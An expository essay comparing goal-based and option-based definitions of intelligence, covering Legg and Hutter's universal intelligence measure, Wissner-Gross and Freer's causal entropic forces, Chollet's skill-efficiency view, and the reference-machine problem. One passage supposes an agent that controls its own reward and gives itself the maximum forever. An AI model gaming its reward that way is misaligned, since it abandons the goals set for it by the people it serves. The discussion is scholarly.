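# Intelligence as achieving goals or as keeping future options open

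## What do the two definitions say, and how should they be judged?

Neither psychologists nor computer scientists have settled on a definition of intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). They granted that no definition is objectively the correct one, but identified features that the definitions share. In these definitions, intelligence belongs to an individual that deals with an environment, involves succeeding at some objective, and depends on how well the individual adapts when objectives and environments change.

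In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed those features into the goal-based definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The rival, option-based definition comes from physics. In *A new equation for intelligence*, a talk for a general audience, Wissner-Gross (2013) described intelligence as a physical process that "tries to maximize future freedom of action", meaning that an intelligent system keeps as many future alternatives open as it can.

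Both definitions are appealing. Suppose a school-leaver choosing a degree has wanted to be a surgeon since she was twelve. She finds out which medical schools accept grades like hers, drops the subject that drags down her average, applies early and gets in. Most people would call that intelligent, and the goal-based definition explains why, since she had an aim and chose the steps that led to it.

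Now suppose the student has no idea what she wants to be. She picks mathematics, because a mathematics graduate can still go into engineering, finance, teaching or research, while a dentistry graduate mostly becomes a dentist. That choice also looks intelligent, and it is easier to explain with the option-based definition, since she has no particular career to aim at. The two definitions conflict when they are applied to the same student. A future surgeon gives up many other careers during years of training, and it is not obvious that this makes her any less intelligent.

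### Agents, goals, options and entropy

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation.

Legg and Hutter give a guessing game as an example. In each round someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A player who guesses correctly wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, and the fallen coins are what it observes. "Always guess one" is a policy. With fair coins no policy does better, because one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. A more elaborate policy is to keep a tally and change the guess if the coins look biased.

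A goal is a ranking or scoring of outcomes, and an agent has that goal if its behaviour tends to raise the score. The agent doesn't need desires or awareness, so it is unclear whether a thermostat has the goal of a warm room. In *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on an essay by the machine learning pioneer, Matuschak reports Sutton's view, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand what it does. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer.

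An option is an outcome that the agent could still bring about. Rain tomorrow is possible, but it isn't an option because no agent can bring it about.

Entropy measures, in bits, how widely probability is spread over outcomes. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Wissner-Gross uses an entropy of possible futures to express how open a system's future is. Entropy increases with the number of possible outcomes and with how evenly probability is spread among them. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, a fair coin has 1, and a fair eight-sided die has 3.

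However, entropy doesn't always reflect how many options there are. A leaf in a gale may land in any of a thousand gardens, so the entropy of its landing place is high, but it has no options because it can't choose where it lands. A traveller at a railway station on a Friday could board any of twenty trains. If her friends know that she always goes home on Fridays, the entropy of her destination is close to zero, but she still has all twenty options.

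### A capacity or a tendency?

The word "intelligence" can refer to what an agent is able to do (its capacity) or what it is inclined to do (its tendency). A retired chess champion who never plays keeps most of her capacity but has lost the tendency, while someone who plays every night and loses has the tendency without much capacity.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a capacity. They call it an "ability" and, in a shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a "very general and flexible capacity to succeed". They want the agent to have some goal, but mainly for a practical reason. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would make no difference to anything.

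Wissner-Gross usually describes intelligence as a tendency. The word "try" implies an inclination, and his essay *Engines Of Freedom*, in the online magazine Edge, is more explicit. It traces intelligent-seeming behaviour to "an underlying drive to maximize future freedom of action". But an agent can have a strong drive and be very bad at satisfying it. A student who refuses to commit to any subject, and so misses every application deadline, wants very much to keep her options open but ends up with fewer than anyone else in her class. Wissner-Gross doesn't describe intelligence consistently, though. Later in the essay he supposes that it is "just an engine of freedom maximization", which sounds more like a capacity, since people judge engines by what they deliver.

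The two ideas can be combined by defining intelligence as the capacity to gain freedom of action. This is easier to defend than a bare tendency, because the student who misses her deadlines now scores badly, as she should. But it is a special case of the goal-based definition. If every outcome is scored by how many alternatives it leaves open to the agent, an agent that raises the score has a goal in the sense given above. Intelligence is then the capacity to achieve one fixed goal, the same for every agent. The combined definition keeps Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments but drops their variety of goals.

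In Amara's transcript of *A new equation for intelligence*, Wissner-Gross argues that goal seeking follows from the drive for freedom, much as a traveller goes through a tunnel to reach many different places on the far side. That may be a good account of where particular goals come from, but freedom of action can still be a goal itself.

One reason to single out the goal of keeping options open is that freedom of action helps with almost any other goal, so a measure of it might stand in for measures of many different goals. A comment on the LessWrong post *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* similarly proposes measuring how far an agent tends to achieve the things that are useful for most objectives, rather than using a fixed objective.

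Other writers require both. *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information*, another forum post, defines intelligence as the degree to which a system turns energy and other resources into work that serves its goals while preserving or expanding its future options. The future surgeon gives up options to reach a goal, so she can't be rated by this definition until someone decides how much the goal is worth relative to the options. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) avoids this problem by defining two separate quantities. One is the effect a system has on its surroundings per unit of irreversible computation, regardless of what the effect is useful for, and the other counts only the part of that effect that serves a given task.

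### Five tests

Nobody can prove a definition true. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, while trying to define "probability", concluded that we should ask instead whether one proposed definition is more satisfactory than another. He judged definitions by their similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science and, last in priority, simplicity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies these requirements to six definitions of intelligence, with the comparison of people and machines in mind. For comparing the goal and option definitions, the requirements can be restated as five tests.

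A definition should fit the clear cases. Chen points out that defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact and simple but useless, because nobody means that by the word. The fit need not be perfect. Zoologists stopped classing whales as fish, against ordinary usage, and biology was better for it. But a definition that ranks bacteria above people is flawed, and Legg and Hutter note that measuring intelligence by number of offspring would produce that ranking.

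Chen thinks the goal-based definition is too broad because tardigrades, which survive freezing and crushing pressure, and viruses that infect many host species would count as intelligent. I think this objection is weaker than it looks.

Staying alive and multiplying is one aim pursued in many places, whereas Legg and Hutter ask for success at many different aims.

 

A definition should also cover different kinds of agents. IQ scores don't, because they rank a person against other people and leave out infants, dogs and anyone else who cannot follow the instructions. A definition should also separate intelligence from physical ability. Chen imagines an ordinary man controlling a robot with superhuman strength and precision. He can solve more problems than he could on foot, but he is no more intelligent. He also achieves more goals and has more options, so the case is a problem for both definitions.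 Matuschak quotes a definition that partly addresses it, from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who called intelligence the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. An option-based definition would need a similar qualification. Breadth can also be a drawback. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) extends the goal-based definition to physical, living and artificial systems, and as a result attributes minimal intelligence even to lifeless matter when outside forces drive it into a more ordered state.

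A definition should also make intelligence measurable, at least roughly. *Fractal AI* (2018), which builds on Wissner-Gross's idea, argues that the usual definitions are too vague to show what an intelligent algorithm should look like. That is a fair criticism of the one-sentence versions, though Legg and Hutter also supply an equation. They warn against tying a definition too closely to tests. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, anyone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and keep improving the tests. Chen is stricter, and rates a definition lower if testing it takes more resources than researchers have, or if the results do not carry over to performance outside the test. A definition can be good even if no existing test fully captures it, but if no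 test could even approximate it, nobody could use it to determine which of two agents is more intelligent.

Many older definitions of intelligence are circular. The psychologist Lewis Terman called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which, as Legg and Hutter remark, only moves the problem to defining "abstract thinking". An observer using the goal-based definition has to fix the goal before looking at the result. Otherwise any outcome counts as success, and a stone that rolls to the foot of a hill has achieved its goal perfectly.

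The circularity is harder to spot in the definition based on options. What an agent could bring about seems to depend on how clever it is. For example, a locked safe is useful only to someone who can work out the combination. If cleverness determines the number of options, and the number of options measures cleverness, the definition explains nothing. Counting everything the agent's available actions could achieve, whether or not the agent would ever think of it, avoids this problem. Opening the safe is then an option for anyone who can turn the dial. But a dull heir to a fortune now has far more options than a brilliant prisoner, so the count describes an agent's position rather than its mind. Only the options that an agent gains or keeps through its own choices could reveal much about its intelligence.

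The last test is whether a definition confuses ability with motive. Chen gives the example of a puzzle game that a machine plays for the highest score and a person plays partly for fun. The person's lower score may only reflect a different goal. Animal researchers face a similar problem because they cannot explain a task to a rat. They have to guide it with food, and a poor result may mean that the rat could not solve the task or that it never worked out what the task was. The goal-based definition is at least correctly concerned with what an agent can achieve, even if experimenters struggle to measure it. The option-based definition fails the test if it is read as a tendency to keep options open, because it implies that a brilliant woman who enters a convent for life becomes less intelligent on the day she takes her vows.

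### The four-room example

A small decision problem lets us compare the definitions and their measures. An agent begins at a start point, where it can go left to a hall or right to room D. From the hall, it can enter room A, B or C, or wait there and face the same choice at the next step. Once the agent enters a room, it can never leave.

| Where the agent is | What it can do | Where that leads |
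|---|---|---|
| Start | Go left | Hall |
| Start | Go right | Room D |
| Hall | Enter A, B or C | The chosen room |
| Hall | Wait | Hall |
| Any room | Stay | The same room |

Nothing is random, and the agent knows the map. The best room depends only on the agent's goal. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) contains a similar layout, with four further options behind one door and one behind the other, but its agents do not know which door is which.

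For the school-leaver, going right is like choosing medical school, and going left is like choosing the mathematics degree, which leaves several careers open. Waiting in the hall is like staying at university for another year, and the layout doesn't limit how many times she can do that.

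## How is intelligence defined as the ability to achieve goals?

McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. This definition provides no way to tell whether a particular animal or machine has a goal, or to compare an agent that is good at chess with one that is good at finding food.

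### When does a system have a goal?

According to Matuschak's notes, Sutton's test is whether people understand a system better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Someone at home does best to think of her thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, because she can then predict what will happen when she opens a window. A technician repairing it does better to think about switches and wiring.

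On this account, having a goal is partly a matter of degree. Gravity already explains why a stone rolls downhill, so saying that the stone wants to reach the bottom adds nothing. But a chess player who assumes that a program is after her queen has help in predicting its next move, which she could hardly do by reading its code.

A definition based on goals can treat a thermostat as having very little intelligence, even though it reaches its goal nearly every day. McCarthy allows for "degrees" of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter consider how well something achieves goals in a "wide range of environments". A thermostat can do only one thing in one kind of place.

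The dependence on an observer causes more trouble. A dog that barks at the postman every morning succeeds if its goal is to drive him away, but fails if its goal is to stop him coming back. Two observers could agree about everything the dog does and still disagree about how well it achieves its goal, because they assume different goals. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by choosing the goal themselves and building it into the test.

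### From expert opinion to a formula

Legg and Hutter took their one-sentence definition from ten earlier ones, most of them by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed good judgement and adapting to circumstances. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg defined it as skill at getting whatever you want in life, such as good grades or a career in basketball. Legg and Hutter's definition includes the words "wide range of environments" because Binet stressed adapting and Bingham stressed new problems. An agent that has to adapt cannot know beforehand what it will face, so success in one familiar setting is weak evidence of its intelligence.

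Legg and Hutter did not list mental abilities in their definition. An earlier statement signed by 52 experts had listed several, including reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter think these abilities matter because they help people succeed, and that a machine might succeed through abilities that people lack. They therefore treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities.

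Legg and Hutter couldn't assume that a machine would understand instructions any better than a rat does, so their framework uses rewards to give the agent its goal. The environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, along with each observation. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the tester sets the task by deciding what earns reward.

Success in a single environment is hard to score because it depends on how much later rewards count. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but the explorer draws level at round 640 and is ahead from then on.

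The usual solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay. If rewards shrink by 5 per cent a round, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject any fixed limit because some task will always require planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They instead require that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1. The score V(μ, π) is then the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and each environment's rewards determine how much speed matters.

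The last step is to combine the scores. Legg and Hutter admit every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, provided it keeps to the limit on reward. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string has a high K, because usually no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the complexity of its description. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, which gives

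Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over all the environments. Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the policy.

The weights are meant to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Because the weights make simple environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average.

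The average matters because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" earns the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying "Yes", but the man has planned from the start to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Over many environments, this kind of luck should cancel out.

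### The measure on the four-room example

The formula can be worked by hand if the four-room example stands in for the whole range of environments. Suppose there are only three environments. They share the same map, and from the start they look exactly alike, but the reward is in a different place:

- Room D pays 1, and the other rooms pay nothing.
- Room A pays 1, and the other rooms pay nothing.
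- A sign in the hall names A, B or C at random, and the room it names pays 1.

One policy is to go right into room D. The other is to go left, read the sign and enter the room it names, or enter room A if there is no sign. The values of K below are invented, and real programs would be far longer.

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Score for going right | Score for going left and reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
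| Room D pays | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Room A pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| The room on the sign pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

Going right scores 1/2, or 0.5. Going left and reading scores 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.375.

The policy that goes left succeeds in two of the three environments, responds to what it sees, and keeps three rooms within reach for longer. It still scores lower than the policy that goes right, because the environment where it fails is the simplest and carries the most weight. No policy can score above 0.5 here, since the agent has to choose left or right before it has learned anything and cannot go back. So on this measure, keeping options open raises the score only if the agent can later use them to earn more reward.

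Legg and Hutter argue that the infinite sum ranks agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and a thermostat would do badly for the same reason. Both would score lower than a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

A learner that also remembers its previous action does even better, and can master an environment that rewards the agent only when it switches between "up" and "down". Looking ahead also helps. In another environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward sixteen times as large. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

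AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on the scale, but they suspect that human scores might not be very high, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

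### The choice of reference machine

The toy result depended on the invented values of K. The real values also depend on a choice, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter assume a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs, and choosing a different machine changes the lengths.

The choice of machine hardly matters when K measures the complexity of long strings. One machine can imitate another using a translating program, so their values of K never differ by more than that program's length. In the formula for Υ, however, K is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

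In the four-room example, suppose another machine gives the three environments lengths of 3, 1 and 2 bits, in the order of the table. The policy of going right would then score 0.125 and the policy of going left and reading the sign would score 0.75, which reverses their ranking even though neither policy has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be almost total. They take AIXI as defined for one reference machine and describe an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. On a second reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.999.

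The trick can also give a bad policy a high score. An environment could behave normally as long as the agent does nothing, but give zero reward forever once it acts. If the reference machine makes that environment simple enough, "do nothing" scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be small if the machines were simple and the agents highly intelligent. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no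 stable solution.

Another suggestion is to allow only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, some standard machine using a short translating program. The standard machine must still be chosen, and the restriction may not exclude much. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI follow a prescribed policy whenever the policy's expected reward is more than a set fraction of the maximum. If the fraction is a thousandth, this machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

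The definition needs the weights. Critics of Legg and Hutter have appealed to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that if all possible problems count equally, no method does better than any other on average. Legg and Hutter answer that their environments don't count equally. That is a good answer, but it means that the ranking of agents depends partly on the weights, which somebody has to choose.

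The objection therefore weakens the formula more than the one-sentence definition, which doesn't specify any weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on making decisions with missing data, similarly supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. When a doctor chooses a treatment, for example, the length of the shortest program that could describe her patients has no clear connection with how many of them she will see or how much depends on treating them well.

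### Can anyone calculate the score?

No program can compute K for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for a string, someone would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those run so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, which tests can approximate.

Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, running an agent in each, and weighting its score by the length of the program that describes the environment. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity could replace Kolmogorov complexity, K. It counts a program's running time as well as its length, and a computer can calculate it. It also fits ordinary usage better, since few people would call a process simple if it took a billion years to run.

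José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure in a test for people, the C-Test. In one question, people have to give the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between a, c, e, g and a, z, y, x. The complexity of the pattern determines the difficulty of the question, and people's results looked reasonable. Legg and Hutter object that the person taking the test only predicts. Her answers never change what happens next, whereas actions in most of life do.

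Legg and Veness (2011) tried to estimate Υ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They call the exact measure only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a program could produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but nobody could be sure when they had settled. The uncomputability of K is therefore an obstacle to exact scores but still allows rough ones. Anyone who builds an approximate test still has to choose a programming language for the environments, which brings back the problem of the reference machine.

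### Whose goal is the reward?

The reward makes the measure precise by giving every agent the same aim. Legg and Hutter argue that this single aim can still cover many different tasks. In a narrow sense, a dog in training only wants treats, but its trainer can use treats to get it to sit, fetch or find a way through a maze.

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, objects that the goal of a test belongs to the tester. The agent may be using the game to pursue its own goals, like a person who plays a puzzle game for fun rather than points. The formula measures how well an agent collects reward, so it measures intelligence only if the agent is trying to collect reward.

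Legg and Hutter concede part of this. They accept that the universe doesn't hand out rewards, and that when someone touches a hot stove, her own nervous system produces the pain. They say a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets what happens and rewards the agent accordingly. They don't want the agent to control its own reward, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever and do nothing else, which they compare to taking drugs.

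Placing the reward in a separate goal system is an improvement, but somebody still has to decide what that system rewards. Measuring optimisation in bits, by how small a set of highly ranked outcomes a process reaches, requires a ranking of outcomes but no reward signal. Bruiger looks to biology for a goal that no tester has to supply. Organisms depend on their surroundings to stay alive, so things matter to them, and he defines biological intelligence as the ability to survive. A machine with nothing at stake would then have only intelligence borrowed from its makers. This definition settles whose goal to use by giving every organism the same one, but a weed would then count as just as intelligent as a person who lives equally long.

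### Skill or learning?

The formula scores an agent on what it achieves, regardless of how it acquired the ability. In the four-room example, the policy of going right scored highest under the original weights without learning anything. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could also score nearly as well as AIXI by memorising what AIXI would do in its first few thousand steps, if later rewards are weighted lightly enough.

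The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that if a machine could succeed in a huge range of environments, they wouldn't care whether it used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) thinks that a definition of intelligence should take into account how a system acquires its skills. With unlimited training data, or unlimited built-in knowledge, a developer can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has almost no ability to cope with a new one. Chollet treats skill as the product of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the outset, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that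 experience.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) restates the idea as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. If two beginners with similar backgrounds reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 20,000, they are equally skilled, but the quicker learner is far more intelligent by this measure.

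The idea is older than machine learning. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist H. Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and use his phrase to ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but the adult avoids mistakes the child would make. Chen observes that schools tend to call children gifted because they learn fast, rather than because they know a lot.

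Chollet's view on this is closer to Legg and Hutter's than it first appears. An agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it is learning, so agents that need little experience already score higher on Υ. Legg and Hutter exclude only efficiency with computing resources from the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

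The main disagreement is over whether to make a deduction for what the agent knows before it starts, which Chollet's formula does and the formula for Υ does not. Chollet's argument is convincing on the question of how a system will cope with something its developers never prepared it for, but less convincing as an account of everything people mean by intelligence. A surgeon with twenty years' experience may learn new techniques more slowly than her students, yet most patients would still rely on her judgement. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, takes a similar position. One of its speakers doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

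Chollet's definition still has the older problems. Someone has to set the tasks and decide what counts as skill at them. His formal version measures knowledge and experience with algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that K comes from, so it also depends on a reference machine. However, he doesn't claim that his definition is universal. He ties intelligence to a particular range of tasks, and argues that tests of general AI should use human intelligence as the benchmark and start from basic knowledge similar to that of humans.

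### What later definitions have kept

Much recent work on defining intelligence concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of AGI definition. It finds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, while Chollet's definition risks being too narrow in practice. His ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force, but a high score may show skill at such puzzles rather than general intelligence.

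The paper also points out that Chollet's definition applies whether or not a system can set its own goals. It also leaves open whether AGI requires more than doing well on tasks set by someone else. Legg and Hutter's agents likewise receive their goal from outside, so even critics of this older approach have kept that part of it.

Other writers also define intelligence in terms of goals but change the conditions under which agents pursue them. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while having insufficient knowledge and resources, limits that Legg and Hutter left out. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, accepts much of this but argues that success at tasks should count for slightly more, partly because people judge animals and human experts that way.

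Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition barely accounts for an agent's body and surroundings. They describe biological intelligence as accurate prediction that lets an organism control what happens to it, save energy and apply what it has learned to new situations. Success still matters on this view, since a well-adapted organism is one that is likely to survive and reproduce. But a system may also have to change its own goals when conditions change, which a fixed reward does not allow.

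*A Matter of Time* (2026) combines survival with Chollet's efficiency in a single measure:

viability × gain in competence ÷ (cost in data + energy + development + time)

Viability here means how well the system maintains the conditions for its own existence. A program that gains 10 units of competence at a total cost of 5, but has a viability of only 0.1 because engineers have to keep it running, scores 0.2. An animal that gains 4 units at the same cost, with a viability of 1, scores 0.8. The paper accepts that a modest learner that maintains itself can rank above a more capable machine that depends on others. That seems right for a measure of independence but awkward for a measure of intelligence, because a brilliant patient on life support would lose most of her score.

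Hochberg stays closer to Legg and Hutter. He still defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals, but separates solving, which deals with the uncertainty immediately ahead, from planning, which breaks a large goal into a sequence of smaller ones. He also measures difficulty relative to the system's ability, so the same goal can be hard for one system and easy for another. In his theory, a system may choose a goal or have to pursue it out of necessity. He adds that the steps towards one goal can also be experiments that improve the system's chances of reaching other goals later, including kinds of goal it has never pursued.

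## Can a drive towards more possible futures produce intelligent behaviour?

Legg and Hutter's agents receive their goal from a tester. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer tried to produce intelligent-looking behaviour without specifying a goal. Starting from the physics of heat, they simulated simple objects that move towards positions with more varied possible futures, and reported that these objects balanced a pole, used a tool and cooperated.

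### From entropy to a force

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because of entropy. Its long molecules can tangle in far more ways than they can lie straight, so random jostling tends to shorten the band. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as

F = T∇S

Here S is the entropy and T is the temperature. The gradient ∇S gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

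The ordinary formula concerns the arrangements a system could have at one moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced these with the paths it could follow from now until a time τ (tau) ahead. A path is a full history of where every part of the system is, and how it is moving, at each moment. Random disturbances from the surroundings mean that many different paths can begin from the same state X. The causal path entropy of that state is

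S(X, τ) = −k ∫ P(path | X) ln P(path | X) d(path)

This is the entropy formula for coins and dice, applied to whole histories. An integral replaces the sum because paths vary continuously, and Boltzmann's constant, k, only changes the units. The force is then

F(X, τ) = T∇S(X, τ)

The force pushes the system towards nearby states from which more varied futures are possible. Its two free parameters are T, which sets the strength of the force and is no longer a measurable temperature, and τ, which sets how far into the future the calculation extends.

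Wissner-Gross and Freer also describe the force in a way that is easier to picture. An object receives a random kick, followed by more random kicks until time τ, and this is repeated for every possible first kick. The force is an average of the first kicks, giving more weight to those that lead to more diverse histories.

The force vanishes in three cases. If τ is zero, there is no future to consider. In endless empty space, no place has a more varied future than any other. In a deterministic system, only one path can follow from each state. That path has a probability of 1, so the entropy is zero everywhere and doesn't rise in any direction.

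As with the traveller who always goes home on Fridays, low entropy doesn't mean few options. Nothing in the four-room example is random, so its path entropy is zero, although the agent can reach any of four rooms. To give it any path entropy, we have to imagine an agent that picks among its available moves at random, with equal probability. The path entropies, in bits, are then:

| Where the agent is | One step ahead | Two steps ahead | Three steps ahead |
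|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Hall | 2 | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| Any room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the hall, the agent has four equally likely moves, which gives 2 bits. One time in four it waits and faces the same choice again, so a second step adds half a bit.

The map has no slopes, so the nearest equivalent to the force is a rule to move to the place within reach that has the highest path entropy. From the start, the agent goes left to the hall, like the undecided school-leaver who picks mathematics. It then waits there, because entering a room would reduce its path entropy to zero. The horizon moves forward with the agent, so the agent makes the same comparison at every step and never enters a room.

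### The four simulations

In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, objects moved within a bounded region while a source of heat jostled them at random. The force acted only on chosen parts of each system, but the path entropy covered the motion of every part.

The simplest system was a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed it towards the centre, which is farthest from the walls and so leaves the most room for random movement. Ordinary diffusion has a weaker effect, in which the particle's average position drifts towards the centre but its most likely position remains where it started.

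The next example was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, which swung the pole up and kept it upright. The wobble reminded Wissner-Gross and Freer of a person standing still. They explain that the cart can easily move an upright pole to any other angle, whereas lifting a hanging pole takes energy. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its motion.

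Wissner-Gross and Freer based the tool puzzle on experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc, representing the animal, could not fit into a tube that held a small disc in place. A second small disc, the potential tool, lay outside. The force pushed the large disc into the tool, which entered the tube and knocked the trapped disc loose. The large disc could then bump into the freed disc, which they call a sort of "play".

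The cooperation puzzle was based on experiments in which two animals have to pull both ends of a rope to fetch an object. Two discs sat in separate compartments, each with a lightweight handle. A string joined the handles and passed around a movable bar that carried a third disc, which was out of reach. A separate force acted on each of the first two discs. These discs lined up and pushed both handles down together, which brought the third disc within reach.

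Wissner-Gross and Freer made several choices that shaped this result. They set the masses and drag so that the two discs exerted a much larger force on the third disc by pulling together than by pulling alone or at different times. They also made the puzzle harder by giving the two discs uneven starting positions, so the string would slip away from one of them unless they timed their pushes correctly.

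The simulated puzzle rewards cooperation, which is fair because the puzzles people use to test elephants do too. But the simulation only supports the claim that objects under this force cooperate when cooperation gives the whole system more possible futures. If freeing the third disc had jammed both compartments, the same force should have kept the discs away from the handles.

The interesting behaviour appeared when both free parameters, the strength of the force and the length of the horizon, were large enough for the system. The cart and pole needed enough energy to lift the pole and a horizon longer than the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. The researchers still had to choose a horizon over which balancing the pole would keep more futures open, even though they did not have to specify a goal.

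The discs also had a great deal of help, because the force on them already reflects the physics of the simulated world. A crow has to discover that a stick fits into a tube. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could learn a model of its world and sample imaginary futures from it. But the force itself doesn't learn how the world works or predict what will happen, and these abilities are a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

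### From adaptive behaviour to all intelligence

Wissner-Gross and Freer call their work a first step. They propose that the force might be a general model of adaptive behaviour (behaviour that copes with changing conditions), and that such behaviour could help organisms survive.

Wissner-Gross has made much bigger claims in public. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), published the same day as the paper, he called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reports his conjecture that intelligent behaviour in general emerges from an agent's effort to secure its future freedom of action. In Amara's transcript of his talk, he says F = T∇S is probably the closest thing he has seen to an E = mc² for intelligence.

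The talk also shows Entropica, software built on the same idea, playing Pong against itself, keeping a social network connected as friends fall out of touch, sending a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal, and buying low and selling high on a simulated stock. The stock demonstration is less impressive than it sounds because the price moves up and down within a range, so buying low and selling high is bound to work. Having more money also means having more options, so a drive towards more futures would look just like a drive towards profit.

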